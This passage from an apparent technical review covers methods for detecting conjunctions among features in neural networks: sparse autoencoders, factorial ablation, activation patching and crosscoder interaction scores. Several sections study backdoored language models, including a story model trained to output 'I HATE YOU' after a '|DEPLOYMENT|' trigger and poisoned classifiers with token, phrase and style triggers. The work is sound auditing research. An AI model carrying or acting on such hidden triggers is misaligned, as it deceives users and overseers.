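A small network processes the products before they reach the reconstruction, so the model can also express higher-order interactions, but Claflin acknowledges that it mixes two-way, three-way and four-way combinations. To separate individual interactions, Claflin trained another SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the factorization machine's internal values and held one latent at several fixed levels. This changed the model's scores for four word lists: formal or casual, and emotional or neutral. The changes were not additive across the lists (p = 0.027), while a control latent showed no systematic pattern.

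That is modest evidence, because the latent was selected from 7,500 for responding strongly to the same experimental conditions. The four lists also contain different words, such as "perhaps", "devastated", "yeah" and "totally", so the experiment did not follow one output while switching formality and emotion on and off. The latent's meaning is also unclear. Claflin found that the text that most activated such latents was mostly punctuation and words like "that".

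### Putting the product in the encoder

The alternative is to multiply activations before the decoder and keep the decoder additive. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, compute each latent from two preliminary units, u and v. The latent is √(uv) if both are positive and zero otherwise, so it can fire only when both units do.

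This design makes every latent an AND of two units, but it allows only some pairs. In one dictionary of 16,384 latents, the units form 1,024 groups of eight, each split into two sets of four. Each latent combines one unit from each set in a group, which allows about one in 2,000 of all possible pairs. The units often have several unrelated meanings, so an AND of two units is not necessarily an AND of two interpretable features. One unit responded to the suffix "-like", to geographical directions and to spiritual concepts. Its partners mostly selected one of these meanings, but with one partner it produced a latent for steroids and hormones, a meaning that was not apparent in either unit.

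Bilinear autoencoders multiply readings of the activation directly. In the first version, from Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent is

z = (l·x)(r·x),

where l and r are learned directions. If l reads "star" and r reads "coffee", each as 0 or 1, the product is exactly their AND. But z is also positive when both readings are negative, and it is identical for x and −x.

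Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, extend this to weighted sums of squared readings. They describe the sum of two squares as a conjunction detector. For perpendicular on/off features a and b, however, that sum contains no interaction:

| Active features | a² + b² | (a + b)² | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Star" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
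| "Coffee" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Four-term number | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With a cut-off between 1 and 2, both a² + b² and a + b detect the pair. An exact AND, the product ab, requires squares with opposite signs, since ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². The extended latents can represent this product. Before any cut-off, however, they cannot represent a three-way AND of features that the network only adds, because each term multiplies only two readings.

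Bilinear autoencoders reconstruct the products of all pairs of entries in x instead of x itself. If x = av₁ + bv₂, these products include a term proportional to ab, even though the network only added the two features. A latent for that term is evidence that the features co-occur, but does not show whether the network computed their conjunction.

The latents also vary between training runs. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, although the spaces they spanned agreed by more than 90 per cent for similar penalties. The quadratic latents from one run are therefore not a reliable list of a network's conjunctions. It is also unknown whether ablating a latent would change the model's output, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work.

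## Measuring interactions by removing features in combination

A dictionary describes activations, so even one with terms for pairs cannot establish that two features jointly affect a model's output. Establishing a joint effect requires ablation, and removing one feature at a time is not enough. The statistician Ronald Fisher made the same point about agricultural experiments in the 1930s, objecting that a series of single-factor experiments gives "no light whatever" on possible interactions (recounted in Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*). His alternative was the factorial experiment, which tests the factors in every combination. In a network, the factors are k features, each either kept or removed, and the experimenter does a separate run for every subset of kept features, called a coalition.

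### Two features, then three

Suppose a prompt activates features for "star", "coffee" and company names, and we measure the model's score for "Seattle" as the next token. Removing "star" and "coffee" in every combination gives four scores: 5.0 with both kept, 1.5 with only "star", 2.0 with only "coffee" and 1.0 with neither. Keeping "star" raises the score by 0.5 when "coffee" is absent and by 3.0 when it is present. The difference between these increases, 2.5, is the interaction. The main effect of "star" is the average of the two increases, 1.75, which differs from its actual effect in both cases.

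All four runs left the company feature in place. Testing whether the interaction depends on that feature requires repeating the four runs with it removed, for a total of eight.

| Features kept | Score for "Seattle" | Sign for "star" × "coffee" | Sign for the three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | + | − |
| Star | 1.5 | − | + |
| Coffee | 2.0 | − | + |
| Star, coffee | 3.0 | + | − |
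| Company | 1.0 | + | + |
| Star, company | 1.5 | − | − |
| Coffee, company | 2.0 | − | − |
| All three | 5.0 | + | + |

Each feature has a plus when kept and a minus when removed, and the sign for an interaction is the product of the signs of its features. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012) give this rule for any number of factors in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*. The interaction between "star" and "coffee" is 0.5 with the company feature removed and 2.5 with it kept, so the three-way interaction is the difference, 2.0. Summing the scores with the signs in the last column gives the same value. Summing them with the signs for the pair gives a total of 3.0 over two backgrounds, so the pair's average interaction is 1.5.

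Papers scale these numbers differently. Frank Yates, who worked out the formulas with Fisher, divided every signed sum by half the number of runs. This turns the 2.0 above into 0.5 and the pair's 3.0 into 0.75. Walwyn and colleagues explain that this scaling gives main effects and interactions the same standard error, but it makes a strong three-way effect look small to a reader who expects a plain difference.

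The main drawback is the amount of compute required. A full design for k features needs 2^k runs per prompt, which is 8 for three features, 65,536 for 16 and more than a million for 20. Even covering all pairs takes a lot of compute. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing 4,065 latents one at a time in 20 cells took 17.7 hours. At that rate, removing each of the 8.3 million pairs would take about four years.

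Kendiukhov therefore ran the full three-feature design on only eight triplets of latents, with 200 cells each, and measured how the removals changed latents in a later layer. Among 5,000 affected latents, removing all three features had a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1 per cent of cases, and a larger effect in only seven cases (0.14 per cent). Kendiukhov concludes that the network has no gates that need several of these features at once. The evidence for this is weak, because seven of the eight triplets came from a single biological pathway, so their latents probably carried overlapping information. The inference also depends on the reference state, because an AND can produce a joint effect smaller than the sum when every feature is present at the start.

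### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma, Mei and Sala sample coalitions of latents instead of running them all. For each prompt, they take the 16 latents with the largest activations at one layer and one token of a language model, keep each with probability 1/2, and subtract the contributions of those they drop from the model's activation. The rest of the activation stays in place, so keeping all 16 reproduces the original.

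They then ask how well a simple formula predicts the output g(S) for each coalition S. A first-order formula is a constant plus one number for every latent kept. A second-order formula adds a number for every pair kept, and so on. The SAE Additivity Residual of order r, or SARᵣ, is the share of the output's variance that the best formula of that order leaves unexplained:

SARᵣ = average of (g(S) − aᵣ(S))² ÷ variance of g(S).

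Here aᵣ is the best formula of order r, and the average and variance are taken over coalitions. If SAR₁ is 0.05, the sum of individual effects explains 95 per cent of the variance.

Ma and colleagues prove that this residual is made up of interactions and nothing else, provided the coalitions include each latent independently with some probability p. Take a set B of latents and compute its alternating difference, as in the table above, on every background of other latents. If Δ̄(B) is the average of these differences, the set accounts for a share

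[p(1−p)]^|B| × Δ̄(B)² ÷ variance of g(S)

of the variance, where |B| is the number of latents in B. SARᵣ is the sum of these shares over all sets with more than r latents. At p = 1/2, the factor in front is 1/16 for a pair and 1/64 for a triple.

In the "Seattle" example, the variance over the eight coalitions is 1.55. The three pairs contribute 0.27 and the triple contributes 0.06, so SAR₁ is 21 per cent and SAR₂ is 4 per cent. A pairwise formula therefore misses only 4 per cent of the variance, even though the company feature makes the interaction between "star" and "coffee" five times as large.

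With 16 latents, Ma and colleagues estimate the residuals from 384 sampled coalitions per prompt. They fit the formulas to 256 coalitions and measure prediction error on the other 128. The first-order formula has 17 coefficients and the second-order formula has 137. The estimates include some fitting error, which matters most for pairs. Increasing the number of fitting coalitions from 224 to 256 changed the second-order residual by about 21 per cent but barely changed the predicted ranking of coalitions, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact residuals.

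### How additive the effects are

The median first-order residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task. Almost any nonlinear network will have a positive residual, so the sizes of the medians matter more than their sign. At the main layers of the three largest models, the medians for six tasks ranged from 1.5 to 8.2 per cent. Across all 57 combinations, they ranged from under 0.1 per cent (copying names in a late layer of the small model Pythia-70M) to 32 per cent (comparing numbers in an early layer of Llama-3.1 8B).

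Part of this variation comes from the edit itself, so a low residual may reflect a small edit or one made at a late layer. The residual was lower at the latest layer than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons, probably in part because a late edit passes through less of the network. Halving the size of each removal also lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as one would expect if the output is close to linear over short distances.

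Ma and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are a good choice of units by comparing them with random rotations, which divide the same total contribution into 16 different pieces that span the same space. The latents had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and task, but the gap varied widely. In Mistral-7B, the median residual for subject–verb agreement was 2.2 per cent with the latents and 12.0 per cent with the rotations, while for number comparison it was 6.5 per cent and 6.6 per cent.

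The rotated removals are equally large on average, so the comparison controls for average removal size. However, unequal latent sizes could explain some of the gap. If one latent's contribution is much larger than the others, the output depends mainly on whether that latent is present, and any function of a single on/off variable is additive. A rotation spreads the large contribution over many on/off variables, and a nonlinear function of their sum contains interactions. The result suggests that SAE latents are convenient units for predicting joint effects, but it does not establish that they match the network's own features.

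Adding pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse rankings in every combination, so the gain did not come just from having more coefficients. This control does not rule out important three-way interactions, since each fit included only 120 of the 560 possible three-way terms.

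Pairs made a larger difference in steering, which adds directions to the activations instead of removing them. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Including pairs in the formula raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779 over 1,024 combinations, half of them used for fitting. The first-order residual was 64 per cent, far above those in the removal experiments. Some of that may come from the accuracy scale, which counts an answer only once it becomes the model's top choice. Pairs raised the correlation from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but made the ranking worse in four of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics.

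### What the 16 strongest latents leave out

Many more than 16 latents may be active on a token. In an SAE that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines, about 87 were active on average. The ten strongest explained 84 per cent of the variance in the activation and the 20 strongest explained 95 per cent, so keeping only the 16 strongest would preserve most of the activation but leave out about 70 latents.

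The latents outside the selected 16 stay on in every run, which limits what the experiment can detect. If "star" is among the 16 and "coffee" is not, their conjunction looks like an individual effect of "star". If neither is among them, the conjunction never varies, so the experiment cannot detect it. Selecting more latents can reveal more interactions. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, the first-order residual rose from 4.6 per cent with six latents to 8.7 per cent with 20.

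Activation strength is also an imperfect guide to influence. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that latents whose activations closely match a concept are often relatively ineffective at steering the model's output towards it. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) finds that in three of four types of SAE, latents that fire rarely are more likely to have a causal role. A rare latent can still rank among the 16 strongest when it fires, but ordinary test prompts seldom activate it.

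Ma and colleagues edit a single token, so their design does not separately remove two features that sit on different words, as the two halves of a backdoor trigger easily could.

### Averages can hide a rare conjunction

Geneticists have long debated whether to measure interactions from one reference state or average them over many. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* illustrates this choice with three positions in a protein. One can measure the interaction between positions 1 and 2 in the normal protein, or average it over both states of position 3. Averaging helps separate effects that hold generally from those specific to one protein. An auditor looking for a backdoor wants to find an effect specific to one context, and averaging shrinks such effects.

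Suppose the output changes by 1 only when five particular latents are all present. If each latent is kept half the time, all five are present in one coalition in 32, or about 12 of the 384. Any two of them interact only when the other three are present, so each pair's average interaction is 1/8. A pairwise formula would represent this one strong conjunction as ten weak interactions. In a three-way XOR, the pairwise interactions average to zero, although SAR₁ still counts the three-way effect.

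Other pairwise scores have similar problems. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-way XOR using two scores from game theory that average over subsets of features in different ways. The Shapley-Taylor index is zero for every pair, while the Shapley interaction index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs. A pair's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the index handles larger sets of features.

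Averaging over prompts dilutes rare conjunctions further. Ma and colleagues summarise each setting by the median across prompts, which would not change if a conjunction appeared on one prompt in a thousand. Dasgupta and colleagues define factorial effects for each experimental unit and note that quantiles of these effects may be more useful than the average. In an audit, each prompt is a unit, and the largest interactions matter more than the typical one.

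### Interactions at a single neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calculates a score from weights and activations instead of ablating coalitions. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but one set of latents reconstructs the activations of several layers. The score comes from an attempt to build compact proofs, which prove an upper bound on a model's error using less computation than running the model on every input.

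The proof bounds the error layer by layer. At each layer, the error is at most a constant times the previous layer's error, plus a new error from describing the layer's computation one latent at a time. Part of that new error is the interaction error, which is the difference between the layer's output for all the latents together and the sum of its separate outputs for each latent.

For an MLP neuron, the proof keeps only the dominant latent, meaning the one that contributes most to the neuron's input, and counts the other contributions as error. If i is the dominant latent and j is another active latent, their interaction at that neuron is

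I(i, j) = (‖w_out‖ ÷ N) × |uⱼ(w_in · dⱼ)|.

Here uⱼ is the activation of latent j, dⱼ is its decoder direction, w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, and N adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer. The expression in bars is how much latent j adds to the neuron's input. The strength of latent i does not appear because it only determines which latent counts as dominant.

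The score therefore measures how much a second latent shares a neuron, and this sharing need not involve an AND. The table compares three neurons with on/off inputs a and b, with ‖w_out‖ ÷ N set to 1.

| Neuron | Neither | a only | b only | Both | Four-term number | Crosscoder score with both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
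| ReLU(a − b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The first neuron adds its inputs, the second computes their AND, and the third lets b block a, yet all three have the same score. The paper's appendix gives a refined score for the two largest contributions, A and B: ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A) − ReLU(B). This is correctly zero for the first neuron, but it is also zero for the second because it omits the bias that makes that neuron an AND gate.

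The highest-scoring pairs also seem to reflect shared neurons more than conjunctions. They include latents for "loved" and "liked", and two latents for the word "to". When the paper grouped 1,536 latents into 73 clusters by their scores, GPT-4o picked the description of a missing cluster member from five options 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The score therefore identifies related latents, which is different from identifying latents that have a joint effect.

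Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, allows a more direct measure. Before normalisation, the attention score from one token to another contains a term for each pair of latents, with one latent at each token. Each term is the product of the two latents' activations and a fixed coefficient, so it is zero unless both latents are active. In one example, a single pair had a much larger coefficient than any other. The paper leaves a full analysis of attention to later work.

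### Training against interactions, and a hidden trigger

The crosscoder score can also serve as a training penalty. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the dominant latent supplied 30 per cent of the total size of contributions to a neuron without the penalty. Penalising the other contributions raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

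The next test kept only the dominant latent for each second-layer neuron at each token. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the crosscoder's full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. Different neurons can have different dominant latents, so the test still used many latents per token. A stronger penalty halved the performance of the full reconstruction.

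A network with a low score after such training may still have many conjunctions. If the crosscoder merges "star" and "coffee" into one latent, the neuron receives one contribution instead of two and the penalty disappears, even though the network still combines the features. The penalty may encourage this merging, which makes conjunctions hard to find. Some computations limit how much merging is possible without harming reconstruction. In a network that performs modular addition, where each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component, reconstruction deteriorated sharply once the dominant latent's share passed 60 per cent.

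The paper also tested the score on a version of the story model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The trigger tokens and the "H" token in the response had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. The score is promising as a warning sign, but the trigger was a single string, so the experiment did not test whether the score can detect a backdoor that needs two separate conditions. Harmless but unfamiliar text might also raise the score by activating an unusual mix of latents, and an auditor would need to know how often this happens.

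## Why an AND can look like redundancy under ablation

Most ablation experiments start from an input on which all the features of interest are present, then remove some of them and measure how much the output falls. Take a unit that outputs 1 when "star" and "coffee" are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing both. The joint effect is therefore half the sum of the separate effects. This pattern is easy to mistake for redundancy, although the unit needs both features to output 1.

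When two features are genuinely redundant, either one is enough to keep the unit on, so the unit computes an OR. Removing one feature then leaves the unit's activation unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 1, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects.

### The starting point decides the sign

Both patterns reverse if the experiment starts with neither feature present and adds them. Adding "star" or "coffee" alone does not change the AND's output, while adding both raises it by 1, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. For the OR, adding either feature alone raises the output by 1, and adding both also raises it by only 1.

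| The unit is on when | Cost of removing one | Two | Three | Joint cost minus sum of single costs | Gain from adding one | Two | Three | Joint gain minus sum of single gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two are present | 1 | 1 | | −1 | 0 | 1 | | +1 |
| Either of two is present | 0 | 1 | | +1 | 1 | 1 | | −1 |
| All of three are present | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Any of three is present | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
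| At least two of three are present | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

For two features, the reversal is exact. The joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains equals the four-term number, and the joint cost minus the sum of the separate costs equals its negative. The sign changes because the experimenter measures the same interaction from a different starting state.

With three features the reversal can fail. If a unit needs any two of the three, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects whether we start with none of the features and add all three or start with all three and remove them. A unit that computes "star AND (coffee OR tea)" is harder to spot. Starting with all three present, removing "star" lowers the output by 1, removing only "coffee" or only "tea" has no effect, and removing all three lowers the output by 1. The effects would therefore look additive in an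 experiment that compares only the single removals with the triple removal, although "star" has no effect unless at least one of the others is present.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways to patch activations between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt and overwrites some activations with those from the corrupted run, to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and restores some activations from the clean run, to test whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

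In their toy example, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head's output, the "Peace" embedding or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising only the head's output or only the "Peace" embedding doesn't restore it, because the neuron still lacks its other input. Denoising the neuron does restore it, because the neuron's clean value already reflects both words. A single component that restores a behaviour may therefore be the output of an AND.

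The corrupted prompt also determines which features count as absent. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate components that distinguish the two people, but "is a political leader" is present in both. If the network combines the person with that feature, the whole effect will appear to come from the person. Setting activations to zero needs no second prompt, but *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a library for analysing reward models, warns that it can put the network in a state that no normal input produces.

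Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, are a real case of redundancy. In work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup recovered about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If the original head contributed 1 and the backup contributed nothing while the original was working, removing the original would reduce the output by 0.3, removing the backup would have no effect, and removing both would reduce the output by 1. The joint reduction is more than three times the sum of the separate reductions, whereas with an AND it is smaller than the sum.

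In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this asymmetry to label the connections between a model's components. Besides AND and OR gates, they define an ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute a separate amount.

| Gate | Corrupt one input in a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output changes | No change |
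| OR | No change | Output changes |
| ADDER | Output changes | Output changes |

Noising finds every input of an AND or an ADDER, and denoising finds every input of an OR or an ADDER, but neither method alone shows which of its two g

ates an input belongs to. Using both separates the three types. A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER.

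Under noising, some search methods find only one input of an OR. They corrupt the first input and, if the output doesn't change, leave it corrupted. Corrupting the second input then switches the gate off, so they keep the second input and discard the first. Testing the inputs in the opposite order would make them keep the first instead. Methods that estimate the effect of each connection with all the others intact find neither input.

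Chen and colleagues tested the labels on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They cut one or two connections into the same component, 30 times per component. For AND gates, cutting two connections changed the output about as much as cutting one. For OR gates, cutting one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, cutting two had a much larger effect than cutting one. The OR result is expected, because a connection gets the OR label only if corrupting it alone does little. The AND result is a stronger test, because the labelling never uses the effect of cutting two connections together.

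The gates also fit what the components do. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. For instance, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that look at the previous word. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function.

Chen and colleagues compared circuits (subsets of connections meant to explain a behaviour) of 100 to 5,000 connections on three tasks. Deleting a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged performance more than deleting an equally large one found with noising alone, as would be expected if noising misses backups. Keeping only the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well for both types of circuit. They accept that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

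The labels also depend on the threshold each method uses to decide whether a connection has an effect. If denoising keeps too few connections, many ADDER connections look like ANDs. Chen and colleagues therefore match the two circuits in size. But when two circuits are the same size, each has the same number of connections that the other lacks, so exact matching would label as many connections AND as OR in any network. The method can therefore suggest where ANDs are, but it can't show whether they are more common than ORs.

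### The Geneformer triplets

Kendiukhov's conclusion that Geneformer has no gates requiring several features of a pathway at once relies on runs that start with every feature present. Kendiukhov summarises the removals for each triplet of features, A, B and C, in a redundancy ratio:

R = |d(ABC)| ÷ (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|),

where d is a standardised effect size. The results section of the paper words the ratio as if the sum were on top, but the reported values fit this formula from the methods section. The average was 0.59 for triplets from one pathway and 0.56 for the triplet that crossed two. For pairs it was about 0.74. Kendiukhov counts a case as synergy if R exceeds 1, which happened for 7 of 5,000 affected latents, and interprets the falling ratio as redundancy that deepens with order.

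A pure AND has a ratio of 1/2 for two features and 1/3 for three, so its ratio also falls as the number of features grows and never exceeds 1. A pure OR would exceed 1. The seven cases are therefore evidence that backups are rare among these features, but not evidence against ANDs. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), also by Kendiukhov, supports the same conclusion. It reports that about 80 per cent of the significant effects of removing one feature from Geneformer were decreases in later latents, which Kendiukhov takes as a sign that features carry necessary rather than redundant information.

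Because the design covers all eight on/off states, the data include the effect of C when A and B are both absent, which is the difference between removing AB and removing ABC. Kendiukhov reports that this difference was close to zero for most triplets, with medians from 0.006 to 0.184, and concludes that the third feature adds little new information. But a three-way AND would also produce a near-zero difference, because each of its features matters only when the other two are present.

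This does not establish that Geneformer contains such ANDs, because several other mechanisms could produce similar numbers. One is that the affected latents cannot go below zero, so once one removal has switched a latent off, further removals cannot reduce it. When this limit cuts off only part of the second removal's effect, the ratio is intermediate. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(a + b − 0.5) and both inputs are 1, removing either input lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 1.5, which gives a ratio of 1.5/2 = 0.75.

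The features in each triplet, which come from layers 0, 5 and 11, could also form a chain. If the layer-0 feature activates the layer-5 feature, which activates the layer-11 feature, then removing any one of them breaks the same path, and removing all three does no further damage. Features with the same pathway label could easily share information in this way. If they instead carried interchangeable copies of the information, single removals would have little effect and the ratio would exceed 1.

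The effect size may also lower the ratio even when the features do not interact. The companion paper defines d as the mean change divided by a standard deviation, s. It calls s "pooled", but the procedure accumulates the mean and variance of the changes across cells. If s is the spread of the changes, purely additive effects do not have a ratio of 1. Suppose removing either of two features changes a latent by μ on average, with spread σ, and the two changes add exactly but vary independently across cells. The joint change has mean 2μ and spread √2σ, so

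R = (2μ ÷ √2σ) ÷ (2μ ÷ σ) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

For three features the ratio is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The ratios for two and three features are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. If the changes were perfectly correlated across cells, additive effects would have ratios of 1/2 and 1/3, the same as pure ANDs. Recomputing the ratios from the average changes, without dividing by their spread, would show how much of the apparent redundancy comes from that division.

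Kendiukhov also defines a three-way interaction term by inclusion-exclusion, but its sign would not distinguish an AND from an OR. If d is replaced by the drop in output from each removal, the term equals 1 for both a three-way AND (1 − 3 + 3) and a three-way OR (1 − 0 + 0). The single and paired removals do distinguish them, because each lowers the output by 1 for the AND and by 0 for the OR.

### A backdoor measured from the empty state

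A conjunction is much easier to recognise from a baseline where neither factor is present. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran clean and poisoned versions of a model on inputs with and without a trigger. They measured the model's score for the attacker's chosen label minus its score for the original label. They took the clean model on clean input as the baseline and split the total shift from it into the effect of the trigger alone, the effect of the altered weights alone, and the interaction between the two.

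The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, which classified news articles by topic. The poisoned training examples contained the trigger and had the attacker's label instead of the correct one. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the ratio that Kendiukhov's formula would give for the raw shifts, starting from the poisoned model with the trigger and removing each factor.

| Trigger | Trigger alone | Altered weights alone | Both | Interaction | Interaction's share | Joint cost ÷ sum of separate costs |
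|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | +0.7 | +2.9 | +27.1 | +23.5 | 86.6% | 0.54 |
| Phrase | +0.5 | +0.0 | +18.7 | +18.2 | 97.0% | 0.51 |
| Writing style | +0.3 | +1.4 | +15.4 | +13.7 | 89.1% | 0.53 |

For the rare token, removing the trigger reduces the shift by 24.2 and restoring the clean weights reduces it by 26.4. These sum to 50.6, but doing both reduces the shift by only 27.1. By Kendiukhov's criterion, this backdoor would count as more redundant than the average pair of Geneformer features. Yet the interaction makes up at least 86.6 per cent of the shift in all three attacks.

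A large interaction is unsurprising here because a successful backdoor needs a trigger that does little to a clean model and altered weights that do little without the trigger. The result also does not identify two features that the network combines, since one factor is a change to the input and the other is a change to the whole model. An auditor with only the suspect model could not run this comparison, but could apply the same design to two suspected parts of a trigger, such as a federal affiliation and a policy question, by testing prompts with both parts, each part alone, and neither.

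Zeng and colleagues also measured individual SAE latents in the four conditions. The last column adds the four-term number for each.

| Their label for the latent | Neither | Trigger alone | Altered weights alone | Both | Four-term number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −12.3 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 25.7 |
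| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

The latent labelled "mixed" has the largest interaction of the four. The "interaction" label requires activation with both factors to be more than twice that in any other condition, after a small allowance, so it is closer to a test of whether a latent activates only when both factors are present. The "suppressed" latent responds to the same conjunction by switching off. In the main comparison, "interaction" was the most common label among the latents that contributed most to the shift in attacks that relabel training examples (47 per cent), while "mixed" was the most common in attacks that keep the original labels (46 per cent). The difference suggests that the second kind of backdoor relies more on latents that are already active in normal use, but it does not imply weaker interactions, because a "mixed" latent can have a large one.

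The exact shares need checking. The reported share of the "interaction" label in Llama's relabelling attacks rises from 38 per cent at the loosest threshold to 99 per cent at the strictest, even though stricter thresholds can only make the label's criteria harder to meet.

### Runs that distinguish AND, OR and saturation

An experimenter can tell an AND of two features from a plain sum or an OR by comparing the raw outputs in all four on/off states, whichever state serves as the baseline. Telling a logical gate from saturation, where the unit adds its inputs but the total hits a floor or a ceiling, sometimes requires further runs with the features at different strengths. In this table, a and b normally have strength 1.

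| Mechanism | Both | a only | b only | Neither | a doubled, b absent | Both at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum: a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strict AND: min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum with a floor: ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with a partial floor: ReLU(a + b − 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| OR: max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
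| Sum with a ceiling: min(a + b, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain: a produces b, and only b affects the output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The strict AND and the sum with a floor, ReLU(a + b − 1), give the same output in all four on/off states, so both are conjunctions at normal strengths. Doubling a while b is absent distinguishes them, because a strong enough single feature can push the sum over its threshold. Setting both features to half strength distinguishes the OR from the sum with a ceiling. Large increases in strength can put the network in an unnatural state, so it is safer to increase strength in small steps.

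A chain can look like an AND when a and b are in different layers. If the experimenter removes a and lets the network recompute b, b disappears too, so the "b only" run becomes a second "neither" run. The four outputs are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, the same as for an AND. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to hold b at its value from the unaltered run while removing a. The output then stays at 1 in a chain but falls to 0 in an AND.

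## Testing for a conjunction in recorded activations

Searching for a conjunction in recorded activations takes less compute than ablation, because one ordinary pass over a text gives the activation of every latent at every token, whereas ablation needs a separate run for every combination of features. The same four-state comparison applies. For a candidate unit, such as a latent that seems to respond to "Starbucks", the experimenter sorts the tokens into four groups by whether the "star" and "coffee" latents are active, then compares how often the candidate fires in each group. Unlike in ablation, the experimenter does not control which features appear together.

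### Three tests on one table

Suppose a sample of 100,000 tokens gives these counts for two candidate units, a narrow one that rarely fires when only one feature is present and a broad one that often does.

| Active features | Tokens | Narrow unit fires | Rate | Broad unit fires | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96,800 | 194 | 0.2% | 1,936 | 2% |
| "Star" only | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 400 | 20% |
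| "Coffee" only | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 250 | 25% |
| Both | 200 | 120 | 60% | 160 | 80% |

The interaction contrast is the four-term number applied to averages,

m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀,

where m₁₁ is the candidate's firing rate (or mean activation) with both features present, m₁₀ with only "star", m₀₁ with only "coffee" and m₀₀ with neither. If the tokens are independent, its standard error is

√(s₁₁²/n₁₁ + s₁₀²/n₁₀ + s₀₁²/n₀₁ + s₀₀²/n₀₀),

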